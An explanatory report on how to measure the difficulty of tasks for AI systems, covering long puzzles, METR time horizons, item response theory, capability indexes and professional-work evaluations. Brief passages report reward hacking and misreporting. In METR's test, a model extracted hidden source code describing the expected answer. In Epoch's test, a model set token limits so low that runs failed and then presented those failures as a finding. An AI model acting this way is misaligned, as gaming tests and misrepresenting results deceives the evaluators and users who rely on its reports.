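| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the p^n formula applied, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Their per-step accuracies would be 99.99% and 99.81%, so a gap of less than a fifth of a percentage point would account for an eighteenfold difference in task length.

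### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and asked it for only one move at a time:

1. The software gives the model the general strategy, the current arrangement of disks and the previous move.
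2. The model returns the next move and the arrangement that results.
3. The software discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are wrong more often.
4. It keeps asking the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It passes the winning arrangement to the next step.

If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

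1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table shows the effect when p is 99.9%.

| Required lead | Success per step | Success over all 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 99.9% | about 10^−456 |
| 2 votes | 99.9999% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9999999% | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. This works only if repeated attempts rarely make the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

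The result shows that a model with a small error rate can complete a very long task if software passes the state from each step to the next and corrects errors. The researchers found the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done either.

### When voting makes things worse

Checker Jumping is much shorter than a large Tower of Hanoi, but voting works less well on it. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for both puzzles and measured the error rate at every step. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers a side, it was almost perfect at most steps but wrong more than half the time at a few.

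Voting can't correct the errors on those steps. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of choosing the right answer from 40% to 23%. The hard steps also differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé found that having a model look ahead improved its results. When the model's answers differed, their program prompted it to continue for eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, then took a vote on the disputed move. A wrong move can cause trouble a few moves later, and the model may then detect and correct it. With 12 checkers a side, o4-mini succeeded 16% of the time with ordinary voting and 56% with this method.

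### Results from 2026

Newer models still have trouble with long puzzles when they can't use tools. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably prevent the drop. They argue that a model following a real method should get worse gradually.

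Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a sharp fall in success as disks are added does not establish that the machine has stopped following the same method. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its success rate falls from 77% with 8 disks to 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

*The Illusion of Thinking* reported a collapse in performance on Blocks World, but *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on puzzles of this type, often by using their written reasoning as working memory.

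Tools can also remove much of the difficulty. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on logic problems of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved all ten of the shallowest problems and Opus solved six, and both did much worse on deeper ones. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow problems, and their performance fell much less as depth increased.

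Practical tasks show a similar gap between making progress and finishing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did best but completed only 37 of 77 long command-line tasks. Many other models made substantial progress on tasks they did not complete. In long runs, 28% of Astra's first 40 commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of steps a model takes can therefore overstate how long the task is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A limit on steps can instead make a capable model look incapable. In *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on hard web tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200.

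### Lack of skill or loss of track?

Testers can start by measuring single steps. They take positions from the beginning, middle and end of the task, describe each one correctly and ask the model only for the next step. If it often fails at this, it lacks some of the necessary skill. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time at every stage, then by the formula it should complete 77% of 255-step tasks. A much lower result suggests that it loses track or is misled by its earlier mistakes.

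Three further changes help to find the cause. Testers should try each one separately and then in combination.

| Change | What it suggests if success returns |
|---|---|
| Supply the plan | The model could carry out a method but had not found one |
| Supply the correct current state before every step | The model was losing track of the state |
| Shorten the task | Errors were building up, or the model was running out of room |

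One change may not be enough. The models Apple tested still failed at Tower of Hanoi when given the plan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when given the state at each stage. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both, added voting, and succeeded. They used a different model, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed.

Starting near the end is also a better way to shorten a task than making the puzzle smaller, since a puzzle with fewer disks may leave out the positions that cause trouble. Suppose a model can't force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Testers could give it explicit rules like those in Torres y Quevedo's machine, show it the board before every move, or start it two moves from checkmate. If the rules are enough, the model was missing a method, and if the board is enough, it was losing track of the pieces. If it still fails from two moves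 away with both the rules and the board, the length of the game is not the problem.

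## Comparing tasks by human effort and by results

Researchers can compare the difficulty of tasks such as repairing a faulty program or planning an experiment by timing people on each task, seeing which machines succeed at it, or rating the abilities it seems to require. They can't compare these tasks by counting possibilities, because nobody can list all the possible moves or calculate the best achievable result.

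### Timing people

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares tasks by how long they take people. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The measure puts very different tasks on one scale, in a unit everybody understands. It should also be somewhat related to how hard tasks are for machines, because tasks that take people longer usually have more steps, and a machine can go wrong at each step.

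A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. Agents, which are models connected to tools they can use over many steps, are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates a horizon in three steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
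2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, from the human time, t:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log2 h − log2 t))).

The horizon is h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would complete 79% of tasks that take people half an hour and 25% of those that take eight hours.

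A model can therefore complete some tasks longer than its horizon, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is misleading where it describes the figure as the longest task a model can complete. A 50% success rate at a given length can also be an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

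A model is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon, and how much shorter depends on the curve. METR notes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that the curve should be exponential if a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

| Success rate | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant risk of failure per minute |
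|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 99% | 3.6 minutes | 10 minutes |

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The latest horizons and their limits

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

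The choice of curve adds uncertainty. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and found that the fit depends heavily on how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures on those tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. With the same results, a 12-hour 50% horizon could fall below eight hours. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new figures were within the old margins of error.

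Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon rises quickly between 2 and 30 minutes may not have improved very much.

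Cheating can make a horizon hard to calculate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might take much less time. Most of the tasks have an automatic check for success, which much paid work lacks.

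In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the press coverage. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with automatic checks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that requires judgment.

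### Where human time stops working

METR's 2025 comparison of domains used nine existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The levels it reported are now out of date, but the differences between domains are still informative.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
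| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

The short horizons for operating a computer may be a poor measure of planning or reasoning. In one benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. But METR also found short horizons on a web benchmark where some agents received the page as text, so inaccurate clicking may not fully explain them.

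A video's length barely predicts how hard questions about it are for a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A longer video does not necessarily require more steps, since the question may concern only a few moments in it. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the amount a client paid, another proxy for effort, did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

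Human time can also mislead because people and machines use different methods. A person needs several minutes to multiply two twenty-digit numbers by hand, while a computer needs almost no time. Human time also depends on who is timed. In Epoch AI's chess trial, the 2400-rated player was over three times as fast as the slowest player and solved more puzzles.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents during their work. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models to users.

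In the headline and summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), only the 46% figure is for tasks of a stated length. The other two figures are for particular kinds of work. We can't tell from the percentages whether monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks are equally long, so we can't attribute the 54-point gap between them to skill alone.

Differences in task length could account for the whole gap. Suppose agents completed 85% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, regardless of the kind of work. If 91% of monitoring tasks were short but only 8% of serving-code tasks were, agents would complete 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving-code tasks. To compare the two kinds of work fairly, we need success rates for each within the same range of task lengths.

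OpenAI described an earlier version of the method in September, in a report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI used estimates of human time as a proxy for difficulty and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 100 tasks produced 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain results, this method would give a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so those successes do not show what agents can do alone.

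The choice of tasks can raise or lower such figures. Researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data like these contradict the benchmark horizons. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimates the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But 26.7 hours is well beyond the range that METR considers reliable, and comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

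Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining gap. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a known way to succeed, while a researcher may ask for something that turns out to be impossible. Naam also discusses this objection. If one request in eight were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 87.5% of the time. If success on the other requests fell with length at METR's average slope, an agent that succeeded at 80% of all 12-minute requests would succeed at about 45% of those just under three hours long, close to OpenAI's 46%. The one-in-eight figure is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad requests. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents reliably do in everyday research, but weaker evidence of how much of the shortfall is due to the agents.

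### Estimating difficulty from results

Item response theory, which exam designers use, needs no human times. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from a record of who answered what correctly. In a common version, the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The test-taker's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is b. When they are equal, P, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%. The discrimination a determines how sharply P rises with ability. The Elo formula has the same form, with an opponent in place of the question. METR's curve is a special case in which the logarithm of human time replaces b.

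This approach can show that a task is hard even when nobody knows why, and it can identify faulty questions that able test-takers miss more often than weak ones. But the difficulty it measures depends on both the question and the group of test-takers. In an invented example, people and game programs attempt the same three problems. If a is 1 and the typical member of each group has an ability of 0, then b is the natural logarithm of (1 − P)/P.

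| Problem | People who solve it | Difficulty for people | Programs that solve it | Difficulty for programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the winning move in Nim with ten large piles | 12% | +2 | 95% | −3 |
| Find a checkmate in two moves | 50% | 0 | 88% | −2 |
| See that a chess fortress is a draw | 73% | −1 | 27% | +1 |

Nim is the hardest problem for the people and the easiest for the programs. In a group with equal numbers of people and programs, 54% would solve the Nim problem and 50% would recognise the fortress. The two problems would then seem almost equally difficult, though this is not true for either people or programs on their own.

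Using one group's difficulties to judge the other, the mistake Brooks described, causes a larger error. A program that solves the Nim problem 95% of the time would have an ability of +5 on the people's scale. The formula would then predict that it recognises the fortress 99.8% of the time, but the programs recognise it only 27% of the time.

Only differences on the scale are meaningful, as with Elo ratings. If no test-taker solves a question, the results give only a lower bound on its difficulty.

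### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI fits these numbers so that the formula reproduces the published scores as closely as possible.

Models can share a scale without taking the same tests if other models' scores connect those tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 50% on a new one. A third model, M, scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. If both slopes are 1 and the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, then A has an ability of 0, M has an ability of 2, and the new benchmark's difficulty and B's ability are both 4. The formula predicts that A would score about 2% on the new benchmark and B about 98% on the old one.

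Such an index can track progress after models have nearly mastered the older benchmarks, when a single test would show hardly any change. Epoch chose its arbitrary zero and units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index also depends on the accuracy of each comparison that links the models. If M had trained on questions from the old benchmark, its score there would be too high, and the estimated distance between A and B would be wrong.

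Even an accurate index may predict performance on a particular kind of work badly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% when graded against the employee standard, 17 points below Fable.

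### Rating what a task demands

An index doesn't explain why a model fails, and it can't rate a new task's difficulty until several models have attempted the task. People could rate it in advance, but their sense of what is easy can be a poor guide to what is easy for a machine.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in Nature, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of language models on problems such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the results with how hard people find the problems. Models did worse on harder problems overall, but no range of problems was easy enough for users to rely on their answers. Newer models declined fewer questions, and many of their additional answers were wrong.

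Those models are now old, but of the nine models that Rada and Lisý tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro never lost at tic-tac-toe. METR found in 2025 that, on one set of science questions, the best models did almost as well on the questions that took people longest as on the others, so human effort no longer predicted which of those questions a model would miss.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces overall difficulty with 18 separate scales. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning and spatial thinking, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. Written rules describe the questions at each level from 0 to 5. The researchers had a language model apply these rules to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, then gave the questions to 15 models.

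A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If it usually answers logical reasoning questions correctly at level 3 but fails at level 4, its ability lies between them. Each model gets a profile with a number for each ability. The ratings also helped predict success on individual questions, including those from benchmarks not used to build the predictor. They also showed that some benchmarks test something besides their stated subject. One test of logical reasoning, for example, also required much specialised knowledge.

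A rating depends on how the rater expects someone to do the task. Large games of Nim seem to require a long search only to someone who doesn't know the binary rule, and tic-tac-toe requires spatial reasoning when played on a grid but arithmetic when presented as a number game. The scales can still be useful if most models approach a task in similar ways, but a task with a high rating may have a shortcut.

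### Can one number measure ability?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that measuring intelligence with a single number requires arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The range of possible goals and environments is very large, so to produce an overall score, someone must sort them into types and decide how much each type counts. For every reasonable way of doing this, they argue, an equally reasonable alternative gives a very different result.

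Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that using humans as the standard doesn't solve this problem, because it favours what one species happens to do well. People find language easy and abstract logic hard, and they can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from either. People fall for optical illusions, for example, but nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

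How much the choice of weights matters depends on the scores. If one model scores 80 and 78 on two tests and another scores 60 and 61, the first is ahead under any weights. If the first scores 90 and 40 and the second scores 60 and 70, the first is ahead only when the first test counts for more than half. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses less information when abilities are strongly correlated. The dispute is therefore partly about a factual question, namely how often each of two real systems is better than the other at something.

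Language models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one underlying number accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores across a set of common benchmarks. Someone who knows a model's results on several of these tests can therefore make a good guess about its result on another. This is strong evidence against the view that language models' abilities are unrelated.

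A correlation between models' scores on different tasks does not show that the models have a single general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, height predicts vocabulary because both increase with age, but a taller adult does not necessarily know more words. Newer language models likewise tend to have more computation, more data and better training, which could improve many separate abilities together. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and cost, such as Fable and Astra, which tied on the index but differed by 17 points on Epoch's work. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out within two months of each other, differ by about 1,000 rating points at chess.

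The correlation also depends on which machines and tasks researchers include. Stockfish plays chess far better than any language model but cannot answer science questions. If the sample contained many specialised programs like it, a single number would predict much less about how machines perform across tasks. Benchmark designers also mostly choose tasks that language models can attempt.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar point mathematically. It defines a system's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks, under stated limits on resources such as time and memory. If a machine always succeeds at one kind of task and always fails at another, its score is 90% when the first kind makes up 90% of the distribution and 10% when it makes up 10%. The claim that the machine is "general" is therefore undefined unless it specifies a distribution.

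Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as general. How much this matters in practice depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks can change an average success rate by at most one percentage point, so only a system close to the required level would fall below it. Altering every task slightly can lower the success rate much more. For example, tiny changes to images can cause a program to mislabel them.

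Even a number that ranks models correctly may not show how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as one extra degree does for temperature. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and then eight as models improve, its growth is exponential when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. Fithian's results suggest that even doublings are unequal steps in difficulty. Progress may therefore be speeding up on one scale but not on another, even if both rank the models in the same order. A forecast about a particular task avoids this problem, because people can check directly how often the next model succeeds at it.

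## Judging what carries over to other domains

The best-known attempt to infer general ability from success at one task was about chess, and it failed. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described their early chess program and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The idea was plausible because people play chess by planning, judging positions and learning from experience, abilities they also use in many other activities.

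The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter similarly guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. He thought it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In 1997 Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions. It had no general intelligence, and its victory explained little about how people think. People need planning and judgement in chess because they can't examine a hundred million positions per second. A year earlier, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told The New York Times he accepted that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as people can fly without flapping wings.

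People have also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into a machine's failures. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that programs still couldn't play even amateur chess, and treated such failures as signs that AI was nearing its limits. Two years later Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat him. His description of the programs of 1965 was fair, but their weakness was poor evidence about later ones.

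### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined animals' perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so it feels difficult even when the underlying task is simple.

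The observation still holds for physical work. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. By then, language models had overtaken experts on tests of graduate-level science.

It no longer holds for much of perception. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) uses a classification that puts visual perception and face recognition among AI's strongest abilities. Evolution alone can't explain why machines learned to recognise objects long before they could reliably tidy a kitchen, since sight is also an ancient skill. Mineault and colleagues argue that AI advances fastest where training data and measures of success are plentiful. That fits this case better, because the internet holds billions of photographs but few records of how hard a hand should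 grip a wet glass.

### What made chess suitable for machines

Success at chess was better evidence about other games than about intelligence. AlphaZero's training procedure also worked for Go and shogi, which share the features that helped in chess. The table compares chess with two activities that aren't games.

| Feature | Chess | Mathematics with checkable proofs | Everyday professional work |
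|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes, the rules of logic | Partly; many rules are unwritten and some change |
| Full information | Yes | Yes, in the statement and the accepted axioms | No; colleagues and clients know things they haven't written down |
| Cheap simulator | Yes, a computer can play millions of games | Yes, a program can check each attempted proof | Rarely; nobody can replay a meeting with a client |
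| Clear score | Win, draw or loss | The proof is valid or it isn't | Often a matter of judgement, which may take months |
| Many examples | Millions of recorded games | A large literature | Many finished documents, but few records of how people produced them |

When the rules are fixed, what a machine has learned still applies later. With full information, it doesn't have to guess what its opponent can see. A simulator that takes little compute lets it make millions of mistakes without harming anyone, and a clear score shows which attempts to learn from. Examples give it a starting point, so it doesn't have to discover everything by trial and error.

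A task can lack one of these features and still be suitable. AlphaZero used no human games, because its simulator and a clear score let it produce its own examples. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but in 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker. Language models first learned to write from an enormous number of examples, without a simulator of conversation or a clear score. Machines will probably do worst on tasks that have few examples and no reliable way to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

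The list is a poor guide to when machines will master a task. Go has all five features, yet no program beat one of the world's top players in a match until 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's victory. Before then, nobody had found a good enough way to score Go positions.

### Mathematics

The number of possibilities in a task doesn't by itself decide whether a machine can do it. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, some with proofs that computers have checked, even though a proof can be any length and the number of possible proofs is therefore unlimited.

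A proof can be checked by formalising it, which means rewriting it in a language so exact that a program can verify every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had completed a proof in the 1990s, so the models did not have to discover that the theorem was true, but they still had to supply details that human readers take for granted. When the checking program rejects a step, a model can try again, so a model that makes many mistakes can still produce a reliable proof.

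A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to values of n divisible by four. Fermat proved the case n = 4, which easily implies the result for every multiple of four. The checker would correctly accept this proof, although it leaves out nearly everything that made the theorem hard. There is also no automatic score for choosing a question worth answering.

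These results are therefore good evidence about other tasks with a dependable checker, such as proving that a small program meets an exact specification. Even among such tasks, a ranking of models on one may not hold on another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate versions of Epoch AI's capability index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 on 167.

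### Professional work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks from the October 2026 round in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

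In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders scored the models' work against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and the requirements the two models met may have been the easier ones. Their score therefore doesn't mean that they completed 65% of the tasks or could save 65% of the staff's time.

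In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. A human designer had made a clean one. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

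The newer models that Hong tested in November did not meet the employee standard on any task either, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so having a model grade itself would not give these tasks the clear score they lack.

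In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, though the two nearly tied on Epoch's index. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but they were level on Epoch's work. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index while being very capable in its own field.

Chance may account for part of the 17 points. If the November round had 11 equally weighted tasks, going from full marks to zero on one task would lower a model's average by 9 points, and each model may again have had only one attempt. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept, because a test that drops tasks once models can do them keeps only the ones they fail. In October, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates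 that work.

Testing different kinds of work can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. An employer would learn more from the results for its own kind of work than from either average.

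The Remote Labor Index tests models on freelance projects. A model succeeds only if human judges consider its work at least as good as a paid professional's, which is a stricter test than a list of requirements. The first agents tested succeeded on at most 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more, so the early result was a poor guide to what later models could do.

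### Why competence is uneven

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a system with good average performance can still disappoint its users. AI is often called "jagged" when it does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans places tasks along a line and assumes the system answers correctly at some points on it. Between those points the system has to estimate, and its expected error grows with distance from the nearest ones.

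Gans compares this to a bridge in which the correct answers are pylons and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the 8-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If only spans of up to 6 metres were safe, the 5-metre average would be misleading.

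| | Original bridge | Twice as many pylons |
|---|---|---|
| Spans | 2 m and 8 m | 1 m and 4 m |
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average weighted by distance walked | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Share of the walk on the longer spans | 80% | 80% |

Adding pylons makes the bridge safer everywhere, but the spans still vary just as much relative to their average length. When the pylons stand at random, the span at a randomly chosen point on the bridge is, on average, twice as long as the simple average span. Gans suggests that larger AI models improve in a similar way, so their average scores rise while surprising failures continue.

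For a task at point x between correct answers at a and b, Gans measures the expected squared error as

(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

In the middle of an 8-metre span this is 4 × 4/8 = 2, four times the value in the middle of a 2-metre span. A user who could see the pylons would use the system near them and avoid the long gaps. Otherwise, the user has to accept or reject the system as a whole, and may reject one that would be useful for many tasks.

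The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres appears only if a benchmark gives every span equal weight. A benchmark that drew tasks in the same proportions as users do would also produce 6.8. The model assumes that the system estimates from nearby answers, so it doesn't describe a program that applies the binary rule for Nim, which is as reliable for unusual piles as for common ones.

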